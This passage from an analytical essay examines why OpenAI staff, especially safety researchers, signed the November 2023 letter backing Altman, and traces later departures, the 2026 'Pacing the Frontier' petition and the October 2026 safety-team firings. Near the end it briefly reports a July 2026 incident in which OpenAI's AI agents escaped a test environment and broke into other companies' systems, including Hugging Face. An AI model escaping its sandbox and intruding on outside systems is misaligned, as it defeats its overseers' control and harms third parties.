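The review also quotes a more specific New York Times report on retaliation. According to people who knew of the board's discussions, Murati and Sutskever had said that Altman sometimes froze out executives who did not support his decisions. If they did, the first two prominent people listed on the letter had complained about how he treated opponents. But Murati later wrote to employees that she had "not been shy about sharing feedback with him directly", and she was still chief technology officer at the time, so at least one senior critic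 had kept her job.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

If employees feared that refusing to sign would harm their careers, what later happened to those who refused is relevant. Aschenbrenner's case is the best known. By his account, a lawyer took him aside in the spring of 2024 for a conversation that soon became adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AGI, on security, and on whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him.

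He described the company's reasons to Patel and answered each of them:

| Reason OpenAI gave, according to Aschenbrenner | His answer |
|---|---|
| He leaked information by sending a document about safety and security to three outside researchers | People at OpenAI often did this to get feedback. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and the company could point only to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 |
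| He already had a warning for sending board members a memo about weak security | A major security incident had made him worry that the company was not protecting its secrets |
| He was not forthcoming when OpenAI investigated | The document was more than six months old, and at first he didn't remember who had received it |
| He discussed policy with outsiders in a way the company disliked | He had talked about AGI becoming a government project, which he thought OpenAI's norms allowed |

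The second reason seems to have been decisive. He said the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him again, because of the earlier warning about the memo. He did not list his refusal to sign the letter among the reasons, though he mentioned it as one of the ways he might have annoyed people.

Nearly all of this account comes from Aschenbrenner. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* attributes the leaking allegation to a person with knowledge of the situation. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment on Aschenbrenner's version. He also conceded that he could have been more diplomatic about security.

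If his account of the interview is accurate, someone at OpenAI still cared months later about what employees had done that weekend. But the lawyer may have been less interested in the letter than in any help he had given the directors, since Woo and Palazzolo described him as an ally of Sutskever. It is also unclear whether he received the warning about the memo before or after the letter. If it was before, his trouble with the company's leaders began before he refused to sign.

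OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov at the same time as Aschenbrenner, also for alleged leaking. Izmailov had worked on the safety team too, and being among the first 505 people to sign did not protect him. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had promoted him, with warm praise from Sutskever, a few months before firing him. If the promotion came after November, OpenAI promoted someone who had refused to sign.

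Leike, who also had not signed, continued to lead the superalignment team until he resigned in May 2024. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Leike said management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised. That could look like punishment for the team's part in the crisis, and Aschenbrenner also included the decision to drop the 20% computing commitment among the changes after November. But that decision hurt signers on the team as much as non-signers, and Aschenbrenner's own explanation was that OpenAI always had something more urgent to do than long-term safety research.

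As many as 49 of the 68 people whose names are missing from the public copy of the letter were still at OpenAI in autumn 2024, and there is no public evidence that the company pushed out most of those who had left.

### How much real support the total shows

People drew different conclusions from the number of signatures. A radio host on Connecticut Public (2023) marvelled at hundreds of employees "all speaking with one voice". At Davos in January 2024, Altman treated it as a sign of commitment, because resigning together "would have torched everyone's equity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if employees saw the company freeze out and punish people who did not sign, many probably signed to protect themselves. In that case, "95% approval" would be meaningless, because nobody could know how many signers believed what they had signed.

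His argument can be put into numbers. Let s be the share of employees who really supported the letter's demands, and assume that all of them signed. Let f be the share of everyone else who signed anyway. Then 97% of the staff signed if

s + (1 − s) × f = 0.97.

| Share of non-supporters who signed anyway (f) | Real support (s) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 94% | 50% |
| 97% | 0% |

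Mowshowitz is right that the number of signatures alone is consistent with any level of support up to 97%. But if most of the staff privately opposed the letter, more than 94% of those opponents must have signed it anyway, which would have taken very strong pressure.

The signing rate among long-term safety researchers gives a rough idea of how often doubters signed. Eleven of about 30 were missing when the letter had 702 names, so at most 63% had signed. If non-supporters across OpenAI had signed at a rate of 63%, the 702 signatures would imply real support from about 76% of staff. If the eleven came from a wider group of 60 safety staff, the same calculation gives only about 52%.

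Both results are very uncertain. The safety researchers included some sincere supporters, so the doubters among them must have signed less often than the group as a whole, which would make real support higher. But doubters elsewhere in the company may have had fewer like-minded colleagues and felt more pressure to sign, which would make real support lower.

Other evidence of support doesn't depend on the letter. Dozens of people announced on Sunday night that they were quitting, before the list of signers existed, so they could not have been reacting to it. Mowshowitz's argument also relies on what happened to non-signers over the following months. Employees could not have known that in November 2023, so the argument holds only if they expected retaliation, as Toner said they did.

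His warning matters more for the safety staff than for the company as a whole. Thirty people are about 4% of 770 employees, so nearly all of them could have signed against their own judgement while everyone else signed sincerely, and the total would still have been 97%.

### Feeling safe, and being afraid later

Voss's statement that she felt safe speaking her mind is direct evidence against a general climate of fear. But she supported Altman, so her experience doesn't show how his opponents were treated. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote that Altman was always nice to him but lied to him on various occasions, and was "deceptive, manipulative, and worse to others". If people's experiences varied that much, Voss could have felt safe while a colleague did not.

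The researchers who held out, such as Leike and Aschenbrenner, are stronger evidence that people could refuse. But refusing may have been easier in their part of the company. Granovetter allowed for people being influenced more by friends than by strangers, and on a team whose leader had not signed, a missing name was much less conspicuous than elsewhere. Their refusal shows that the pressure on them was not overwhelming, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure was on a safety researcher whose manager and closest colleagues had all signed.

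Clearer evidence of fear comes from June 2024, when current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. They wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". All four signers of this letter who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Three of the former employees who gave their names (Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright) were not among the 702 names on the November 2023 staff letter.

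Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, objected that people who worried about AGI had always been free to say so publicly, with the support of the companies' leaders, as long as they did not share confidential information. By June 2024, staff had learned about the exit agreements and Aschenbrenner's dismissal, which gave them reasons to be afraid that they had not had the previous November.

OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the company's handling of their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak, though until the week before, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. OpenAI defended its decision by alleging a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If their account is right, a workplace can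 go from open to fearful within days, so fear in 2024 or 2026 doesn't prove that people were afraid in 2023. The openness they remember is not good evidence about the weekend of Altman's firing either, because Balesni helped found another organisation, Apollo Research, in 2023, and Wang returned to OpenAI only in 2025.

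## What would tell the four explanations apart

Soon after the staff letter appeared, people outside OpenAI guessed online at why employees had signed it. Perhaps they liked Altman, wanted to sell their shares, feared that the company would collapse, or did not want to be on a short public list of people who disliked the boss. Someone who worked in finance thought a signer might have wondered how the directors would treat her if this was how they treated a chief executive. Another guess was that employees had nothing to lose by signing because the letter wasn't binding.

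All four explanations predict that safety researchers would sign the letter, so the 747 signatures cannot show which is right. The explanations differ in how many safety staff they predict would have signed if circumstances had been different. The table gives these predictions for four changes in circumstances.

| Change | Keeping OpenAI together | Trusting Altman over the board | Money | Pressure |
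|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | No change | No change | No change | Fewer |
| Share sale already completed | No change | No change | Fewer, among people who could sell | No change |
| Board's evidence published | Fewer, if colleagues then stay | Fewer | Little change | Little change |
| No offer from Microsoft | Fewer | Little change | Fewer, because quitting costs more | Little change |

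The last column is simplified. The pressure on each employee depended on how many others had signed, so if published evidence had led 200 people elsewhere in the company not to sign, some of those who signed to fit in would not have signed either.

### A secret ballot

A useful ballot would hide the names but show the running total. Some researchers may have thought OpenAI was about to collapse because they saw that most of their colleagues were ready to leave. If the ballot hid the total as well, support could fall because the names were hidden or because the total was.

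OpenAI's staff never held such a vote. The June 2024 letter on the right to warn did let people sign anonymously, and six of its thirteen signers did so, according to *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. The six included all four who still worked at OpenAI, but only two of the other nine. This is what we would expect if signers feared their employer. But these people were criticising AI companies, while the signers of the staff letter were backing their chief executive.

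Business Insider's anonymous interviews from December 2023 are closer in time to the letter. According to Sohail's summary, some employees said they had felt pressured to sign, but the summary does not give their number or their teams. So at least a few people would probably have chosen differently in a secret vote, but none of them is known to have worked on safety.

### A share sale already completed

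This change is the least far-fetched of the four, because the offer was due to close at the start of December and the directors could have waited about two weeks. They had a reason not to wait, because Altman had already discussed removing Toner from the board, and any delay gave him more time to do it or to find out about their plan.

Even after a sale, employees would have kept any unsold units, whose value still depended on OpenAI. A fall in signatures would therefore show the effect of the immediate cash, but if signatures did not fall, people might still have signed to protect their remaining equity.

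Employees who joined in 2023 had nothing to sell that winter, so they provide a rough comparison. Even if all 23 people missing from the final count of 747 were new hires, 347 of about 370 new hires signed, or 94%. New hires made up about 48% of the staff, so the chance to cash out cannot directly explain a large part of the letter's support. It could still have affected new hires indirectly, because the employees with the most equity tended to be senior, and a new hire whose manager wanted the sale to go ahead may have felt pressured to sign.

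### Evidence published by the board

Murati, who had supplied much of the board's evidence, and Sutskever, who had compiled it, both still signed the letter. Murati affirmed under questioning that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her, but she still wanted him as chief executive. "I was concerned about the company completely blowing up," she said (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). Sutskever's reason was similar. Their signatures suggest that good evidence against Altman would not have stopped someone from signing if they thought OpenAI would collapse without him. But both helped run the company and had a part in his firing, so an ordinary researcher might have reacted differently.

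Safety staff would probably have cared most about Altman's alleged false statement that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip a safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) calls it perhaps the most striking part of Murati's testimony. The outside directors seem to have known of this allegation before they fired Altman, because Sutskever's memo included a section accusing him of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the review.

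But Sutskever had heard the story only from Murati. He said in his deposition that he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. If the directors had published the allegation, the staff would have turned to Murati to find out whether it was true. That weekend she texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", which Field took to refer to the board's Sunday statement. Published evidence might have won over many safety researchers if Murati had confirmed it, but probably far fewer if she had stayed silent and signed the letter.

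### No offer from Microsoft

Without Microsoft's offer, Campbell would have lost much of her stated reason for signing, because she feared her colleagues would end up there. Sutskever's reason would still have applied, since OpenAI could also have collapsed if its staff had scattered to other companies. Jones said other technology companies saw a huge opportunity in OpenAI's troubles. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She presumably meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI that year.

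A fall in signatures would be hard to interpret, though, because with no employer ready to take everyone, threatening to resign would have been riskier for employees whatever their motive, especially those on work visas. It would help to know whether the employees who dropped out were those who feared Microsoft or those for whom losing a job was riskiest.

Most of the staff publicly backed Altman on Saturday night, and dozens announced on Sunday night that they were quitting, so Microsoft's offer did not start the revolt. It may not have prompted the letter either. Sometime between early Sunday evening and Monday morning (Field does not give the exact time), Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". The final text mentions Microsoft's promise of jobs, but employees could have added that to an earlier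 draft. If a draft written before the offer already threatened resignations, Campbell's fear of Microsoft could not have prompted the letter, though it could still explain why she signed it.

### Tests that records could support

The public lists and OpenAI's staff records could support three comparisons. The simplest uses the order in which people signed. McKay, in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, logged more than 650 names at 11:45 am, 700 at 2:11 pm and 737 at 6:58 pm, probably in Eastern time, so the pace fell from about 20 new names an hour to about 8. People who signed in the slow final hours did so after nine in ten of their colleagues, so reluctant signers should be most common among them. Pressure would look like a more likely explanation if safety staff were heavily concentrated in that group, and a less likely one if they had signed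 at the same pace as everyone else.

Of the seven people from the two safety papers who are known to have signed by the time of the 702-name copy, three were among the first 505. If all 702 people had signed in random order, about five of the seven should have been in the first 505, and the chance of three or fewer is about 10%. That is too weak to show that safety staff hesitated, particularly as Lowe, Markov and Krueger also signed early. People could also have signed late because they were asleep, got the link late or were waiting for the crashed document to work. The document's edit history, if anyone kept it, would help show whether the crash delayed people, and internal messages could show who received the link and when.

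The natural test of the money explanation is to compare the signing rates of employees who could sell their equity and new hires, who could not. The final list is nearly useless for this, because the new hires' rate could be at most six percentage points below everyone else's. The list of 505 names allows a larger difference because 265 people were missing from it.

Employees who could take part in the pending share sale had usually been at OpenAI longer than those who couldn't. They were likely to have more friends there, more senior jobs and more experience of working for Altman, any of which could make them sign sooner. A fairer test would compare only people who joined shortly before or after the cutoff for selling, which was around the end of 2021 if employees needed two years at the company to qualify. People hired a few months apart should be similar in most other ways, so a sharp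 difference in how soon they signed would suggest that the sale influenced them. If there was no difference, the sale probably mattered little, though the rest of their equity might still have mattered. OpenAI would have to release hiring dates and eligibility records, and it may have hired too few safety researchers around then to draw conclusions about them separately.

The third comparison is between safety teams and other research teams of similar seniority. So far, the only comparison for the safety researchers' signing rate is the rate for the whole company, which also includes recruiters and accountants. If other senior researchers were missing from the 702 names just as often, the safety researchers' lower rate would have more to do with being researchers than with caring about safety. If other senior researchers signed much more often, the safety staff probably had particular doubts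 or felt less pressure.

Leike's refusal to sign makes this result harder to interpret, because it may have influenced his team. Karpathy also did not sign, and he was not safety staff, so the people who worked most closely with him could serve as a check. If they too were missing from the letter unusually often, a senior colleague's refusal may have mattered more than views on safety. The comparison should use team lists from November 2023, since later lists would leave out people who had quit.

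### How several motives make one signature

Each of these tests looks for the effect of one motive, but most signers probably had more than one. Suppose a researcher signs if her reasons add up to at least 10 points. Concern for OpenAI's survival contributes 6, her equity 3 and her colleagues' expectations 3, so she signs with 12. Removing any one of these reasons leaves her with at most 9, and she doesn't sign. She would therefore have decided differently if a completed sale had removed her financial motive, or if a secret ballot had removed the pressure from colleagues. Someone who studied only one of these changes could easily conclude that the motive it removed was her only reason for signing.

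The opposite mistake is also possible. If her equity and her colleagues' expectations were each worth 10 points, neither change alone would alter her decision, because the remaining motive would be enough for her to sign. Someone who tried each change separately would conclude that she cared about neither. Only a secret ballot held after the sale would show that she had cared about both.

The motives could also strengthen one another during the day. Each new signature made a mass departure more credible, which lowered the likely value of equity in an OpenAI that kept its board. An employee who had no financial reason to sign at dawn might therefore have had a strong one by noon. The growing likelihood of a mass departure would also have given anyone worried about the safety teams more reason to worry.

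Different motives can also matter at different points. A researcher might want Altman back partly because of her equity, sign on Monday morning because her whole team has, and explain two years later that she was trying to protect safety work. If she did care about safety work at the time, she could be telling the truth and still leave out what made her sign.

### Reasons given afterwards

The reasons signers have given depend a lot on the setting. Speaking under their own names, Voss, Campbell and Sutskever cited trust in the leadership, fear of Microsoft and concern for the company. People who spoke anonymously to Business Insider were more willing to mention money and pressure. Few people would want to tell a jury that they signed for the money, so the lack of such testimony doesn't show that the motive was rare.

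The anonymous accounts have problems too. The person who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked" was a former employee still in touch with current staff, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), and was describing other people's intentions. DailyAI also reported, from the same interviews, that staff were ready to leave but would have preferred to join other AI start-ups. These accounts came within three weeks of the letter, so memory was less of a problem than at the trial, but everyone already knew the threat had worked.

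People who left OpenAI before mid-2024 had another reason to be careful, because their exit agreements put their vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. A former safety researcher who had signed the staff letter out of fear could hardly say so without criticising OpenAI, so silence from that period is weak evidence that nobody felt afraid. OpenAI later said it would release former employees from these terms. What they have said since is more useful, but it relies on older memories.

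Sutskever's deposition shows how hard it can be to recover an old opinion. Asked how he had reacted to Toner's remark about destroying the company, he said he did not remember, but moments later he was sure he had disagreed with it at the time. He may have remembered his opinion and forgotten his reaction, or he may have worked out what he must have thought. He also said he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend, but he followed his lawyer's instruction not to say what it had been worth, which makes it harder to judge how much he stood to lose.

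His equity came up again at the trial. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that Musk's lawyers tried to have him treated as a hostile witness because of it. The judge refused but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him. He told the court that he "felt a great deal of ownership of OpenAI" and had put his life into it. In context he meant attachment, but someone in his position could hardly separate his attachment from the billions of dollars he stood to lose.

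Campbell's account has more in its favour. Musk's side called her, yet she testified that his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to SarkariForms, which appears to repost Business Insider's report. That testimony didn't help Musk's side, so she was probably not just repeating its argument. She also said that "at the time" she understood Altman's return to be the best way to save OpenAI, so she was at least trying to separate that belief from what she learned later. She could still have been wrong about how much it influenced her.

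Messages sent that weekend would be better evidence than any of this. Murati's text about losing researchers supports her later testimony that she feared for the company, because she wrote it while the outcome was still uncertain. Similar messages from safety staff, especially private ones to friends who had no say in their careers, could show what they expected to happen if they did not sign. None have become public.

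## What the letter showed about whom safety staff answer to

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote that staff like them were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", The Hill reported. Their reason was that governments were not yet overseeing the companies effectively. If they were right, what safety staff do when a company's managers are in conflict with its board matters a great deal. In the best-known case, in November 2023, most of OpenAI's safety staff seem to have sided with the managers.

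The most pessimistic reading is that safety staff side with their employer when it matters, so nobody should rely on them as a check. On this view their motives hardly matter, because a board that needs its safety researchers' support is no better off if they signed against it reluctantly.

A more generous reading is that the safety researchers who signed were rejecting only this board. Four directors had fired a popular chief executive and would not explain why. A researcher could want them gone and still be willing to back a more competent board, or the same one in an open dispute about a dangerous model. In that case, we could not infer her wider loyalties from her signature.

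The letter can also be read as evidence that employees can overrule whoever formally controls an AI company if somebody coordinates them. The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, but the staff overturned their decision within five days. In principle, employees could use the same power to stop a release.

One difficulty with the bleak reading is that the signers formally defied their employer, since the directors sat at the top of the organisation. They sided with the executives they worked for every day and with nearly all of their colleagues. If safety staff generally behave this way, any board whose authority exists mainly on paper is in a weak position.

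November was also a poor test of whether safety staff would put safety first, because the company's leaders kept telling them the dispute was not about safety. The later actions of signers and non-signers are better evidence.

### Whether signing meant rejecting the Charter

Soon after the letter appeared, some people outside OpenAI argued that the signers must have opposed the Charter. The board existed to stop things like the value of employees' equity from determining how the company was run. Nearly all the employees then demanded that the board resign, many apparently with their equity in mind. One critic was struck by how many people, including employees, treated Toner's remark about destroying the company as proof that she was a zealot, even though she was applying the Charter. He compared them to Americans who had never heard of the First Amendment and were outraged when a candidate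 promised not to restrict free speech.

Another version of the argument is that a company offering both principles and extremely high pay will mostly attract people who want the pay, because they are much more common than people who would work for the principles alone.

The signers may have thought they were protecting the mission. They accused the directors of undermining it but did not challenge the Charter or the nonprofit's control, which they could support while still wanting the directors replaced. But their words are weak evidence of their motives, because appealing to the mission required no sacrifice and Altman's supporters would have used the same language whether or not they meant it.

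Some signers later did something that is harder to explain away. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief opposing the company's plan to free itself from the nonprofit. Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, wrote that the change would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", according to NBC San Diego. The twelve included Campbell, Krueger and Markov, who had all signed the staff letter, as well as Kokotajlo, whose name was missing from the 702. The Decoder reported that some of the former employees had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed that nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical. (The judge refused to accept the brief, because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court.)

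Three people who demanded in 2023 that the board resign were trying 17 months later to keep a nonprofit in charge of the company. That is very hard to reconcile with the claim that they opposed the Charter. But they are only three of more than 700 signers, and all three had left OpenAI by then, so they could speak up without risking their jobs.

Markov's declaration also partly supports the critics. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter "as a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and that it did nothing to restrain the company's growth. If he is right, safety staff believed in the Charter more than the leaders they helped to bring back did. The argument about the Charter would then be wrong about what these signers believed, but it may still be right about what they did. By forcing out all the outside directors who had tried to enforce it except D'Angelo, they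 made it less likely that anyone would try again.

### Who left in 2024

Leike and Sutskever resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike, who had not signed the letter, said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He thought safety had lost out to new products over the previous few years. Sutskever, who had signed, wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial".

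The difference between the signer and the non-signer may not have been one of loyalty, because Sutskever had other reasons to be polite. He had billions of dollars at stake, and OpenAI's exit agreements still threatened the equity of anyone who criticised it. He had also voted to fire Altman and then gone back on it, so he may have had enough of public argument.

According to The Decoder, Vox counted at least seven employees working on AGI safety who had left since November. Five of the seven were missing from the 702 names: Leike, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner. Sutskever and Izmailov had signed. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, so their departures are evidence of the company's opinion of them rather than of their loyalties.

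By August more had left. Of the 30 or so people Kokotajlo counted as working on AGI safety, about 16 remained, so nearly half had gone. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had organised the departures and that it was "just people sort of individually giving up". He could not speak for everyone's reasons, and an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record. At the trial, Campbell gave a similar proportion for her own team.

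Whether signers left as often as non-signers is harder to establish. By autumn 2024, eight people who had worked on the superalignment team or closely with it had signed the letter and since left: Bills, Izmailov, Kirchner, Lowe, Markov, Schulman, Sutskever and Sherry Lachman. Ten of the eleven known to be missing from the 702 names had gone too. Taking Kokotajlo's 30 as the size of the whole group gives these rates:

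| Group | Had left by autumn 2024 | Size of group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone among the 702 signers | At least 37 | 702 | 5% |
| Safety researchers who signed | 8 | At most 19 | At least 42% |
| Safety researchers missing from the 702 | 10 | At least 11 | At most 91% |

The 91% departure rate among the eleven known non-signers is nearly useless, because people found most of the eleven by looking at who had left. If six of the researchers who stayed had also not signed, 10 of 17 non-signers would have left (59%), compared with 8 of 13 signers (62%), and the difference would disappear. Six more non-signers is far more than the company's overall non-signing rate of 9% would suggest, so non-signers probably did leave more often, but the size of the difference is unknown.

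The 42% figure is more reliable. The group in the table must be somewhat larger than the one Kokotajlo had in mind, since it lost 18 people and his lost 14. But even if it had 40 members, 8 of at most 29 signers would have left, or 28%. Safety researchers who had signed were therefore leaving at more than five times the rate of signers in general, so signing in November didn't mean they had a lasting loyalty to OpenAI.

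*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), which reproduces a 2026 petition's public list, shows four people who had signed the staff letter, Bills, Kirchner, Markov and Mossing, working at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, alongside Leike and Saunders. Gao, whose name was missing from the letter in 2023, was still at OpenAI. Using the letter to predict who would stay would have given the wrong answer for all five.

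This is the best support for the view that the signers had rejected only one board, but it is limited because moving to another leading AI company is not much of a sacrifice. Employees who had been able to sell units in the tender offer also had less money to lose by leaving. A researcher who had signed partly for her equity might well have waited for that sale before resigning.

The departures also suggest that staff had more power when they threatened to leave together than when they resigned individually. In November 2023, hundreds of people threatened to leave on the same day and got most of what they wanted. In 2024, around 14 safety researchers left one at a time over several months, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team. It set up a new safety and security committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. Those steps may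 have been partly a response to the resignations, but they did not give Leike the change in priorities he wanted.

Each resignation also left fewer people to object the next time. Of the 16 or so safety researchers still at OpenAI in August 2024, Gao is the only one known to be missing from the 702 names. Kokotajlo warned Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company "is shaped by what the majority thinks" and by people's incentives. If the doubters keep leaving, safety staff could side with their managers more and more reliably without anyone changing their mind.

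Kokotajlo had begun to think about leaving before the crisis, and he said the removal of directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". This suggests that he had seen the directors as people who could act on his concerns.

### Letters with the company's support and without it

OpenAI employees have signed other collective letters since 2023, which show how they behave when the company's leaders are not asking for their support. In June 2024, thirteen people called for a "right to warn": an end to agreements that ban criticism, an anonymous way to report risks, and protection from retaliation. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported in February that more than 200 employees of the two companies had backed Anthropic, a competitor, in refusing to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating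 with both Google and OpenAI at the time.

The largest of these letters is the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. Its signers warned of a real risk that AI research done by AI would speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow the leading companies down together, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed within about a day, and Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, among them.

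| Letter | Signers at OpenAI | Position of OpenAI's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, November 2023 | About 747 of 770 | Top executives signed it |
| Right to warn, June 2024 | Four current employees, all anonymous | Did not endorse it |
| Military limits, February 2026 | Some of the 200 or more at Google and OpenAI | In talks with the Pentagon |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 394 | Endorsed it |

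OpenAI's employees signed in large numbers when their leaders approved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had helped shape the petition's wording, so nobody at OpenAI had to defy a manager to sign it. The February letter is a partial exception, because its signers publicly took a rival's side and wanted their own companies to accept a limit while those companies were still negotiating. It is hard to give this much weight without knowing how many of them worked at OpenAI or on safety.

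The use of anonymity fits the same pattern. When akrolsmir copied the petition's list, about 58 of the 330 signers from OpenAI (18%) had not given their names, compared with about 26% at the other companies. All four OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter stayed anonymous. If each had an 18% chance of doing so, the chance of all four doing so would have been about 1 in 1,000, though they may well have decided together, which would make the result less surprising. Still, OpenAI's staff seem to have been much more comfortable putting their names to a warning about AI in general than to a criticism of how AI companies treat the people who warn.

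Achiam, a long-serving employee, objected to the right-to-warn letter in 2024. Zvi quoted his complaint that it would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they saw fit. Achiam's one rule was not to share confidential information. But he was willing to say in public that AI might need to slow down, and two years later he signed the petition, adding that he hoped any new powers for governments would not be excessive.

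That is a respectable position, since a company that expects its safety staff to leak will stop telling them things. But it limits their ability to act as a check on the company. A researcher who follows Achiam's rule can take worrying confidential information only to managers and directors. She then depends on the board to act, and future directors had just seen in the staff letter that employees may threaten to quit and demand the board's resignation if it does.

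### Why 9% and 97% are not comparable

Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. That is roughly 9% of the company's workforce of about 4,500 in 2026, compared with the 97% who signed the staff letter. The difference does not show that OpenAI's employees care ten times as much about their chief executive as about the risks of AI.

The figures themselves are uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count of 350 OpenAI signers on the evening of 28 July, or 3.3% of the 10,473 people who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn. LinkedIn lets anyone claim an employer, so that total is probably too high, and the percentage depends heavily on which total is used.

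The bigger problem is that the two groups were answering different questions in different circumstances. In 2023 everyone at OpenAI risked losing their job, equity and colleagues within days, and the letter was the main topic of conversation. In 2026 a busy engineer could agree with the petition and not get round to signing it. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so many employees may never have been personally asked to sign.

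Not signing was also more conspicuous in 2023 than in 2026. The last people to hold out against the staff letter were among only 23 whose names were missing, while more than 4,100 people at OpenAI did not sign the 2026 petition, so nobody could read anything into one absence. If pressure added signatures in 2023, there was much less of it in 2026, and the petition's 9% may be the more accurate measure of enthusiasm.

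The petition also says little about safety staff in particular. Its signers included OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, and researchers on alignment, preparedness and monitoring, but there is no public list of everyone on those teams to divide by. If OpenAI had 300 safety staff and 200 of them signed, most of the company's safety experts would have backed the petition while the overall figure stayed at 9%. (Both numbers are invented.)

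Some signers wrote comments, which are more informative than the percentages. Gao described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and argued that because nobody would stop alone, "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. Neither man sounds as if he had adopted his employer's commercial interests as his own. But both still worked there, and they could sign the petition without contradicting themselves because it called for all the companies to slow down together and made no separate demand of OpenAI.

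Schulman signed the staff letter in 2023 and the petition in 2026, when he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company. He said he signed the petition to help "establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A letter gives its signers power by showing each person who might act how many others would act too. The staff letter did this with a running total and a deadline. Its signers also made a threat, while the petition's signers did not say what they would do if governments ignored them.

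### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. All three had signed the petition, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

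OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the investigation. After the researchers published their letter on 8 October, OpenAI repeated that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies, CBS News reported. It said they had breached its trust and that it had not fired them for raising concerns.

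Each of the researchers gave a different account of what had happened:

| Researcher | Reason for the firing, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which he says he learned only verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and the rules were still being written during the investigation |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
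| Balesni | His contacts outside the company, as he understood it | He was working on commitments across companies to keep AI reasoning readable, with the knowledge of directors and senior executives |

Outsiders cannot tell whose account is accurate. If OpenAI's is, the researchers broke rules that any company might enforce, and the case has little to do with allegiance. If the researchers' is, they believed their work made them answerable to outside experts as well as to their managers, and they lost their jobs in a dispute over the limits of each duty. They called researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense against things going wrong". Both accounts are consistent with Achiam's rule, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as sharing confidential information.

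Either way, the firings count against the view that safety staff simply side with their employer. Korbak and Balesni spent their last months at OpenAI helping to investigate one of its worst failures, with the company's approval, and afterwards all three criticised it publicly under their own names. But the firings also show why it is hard to rely on such people, since OpenAI could remove them in an afternoon. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

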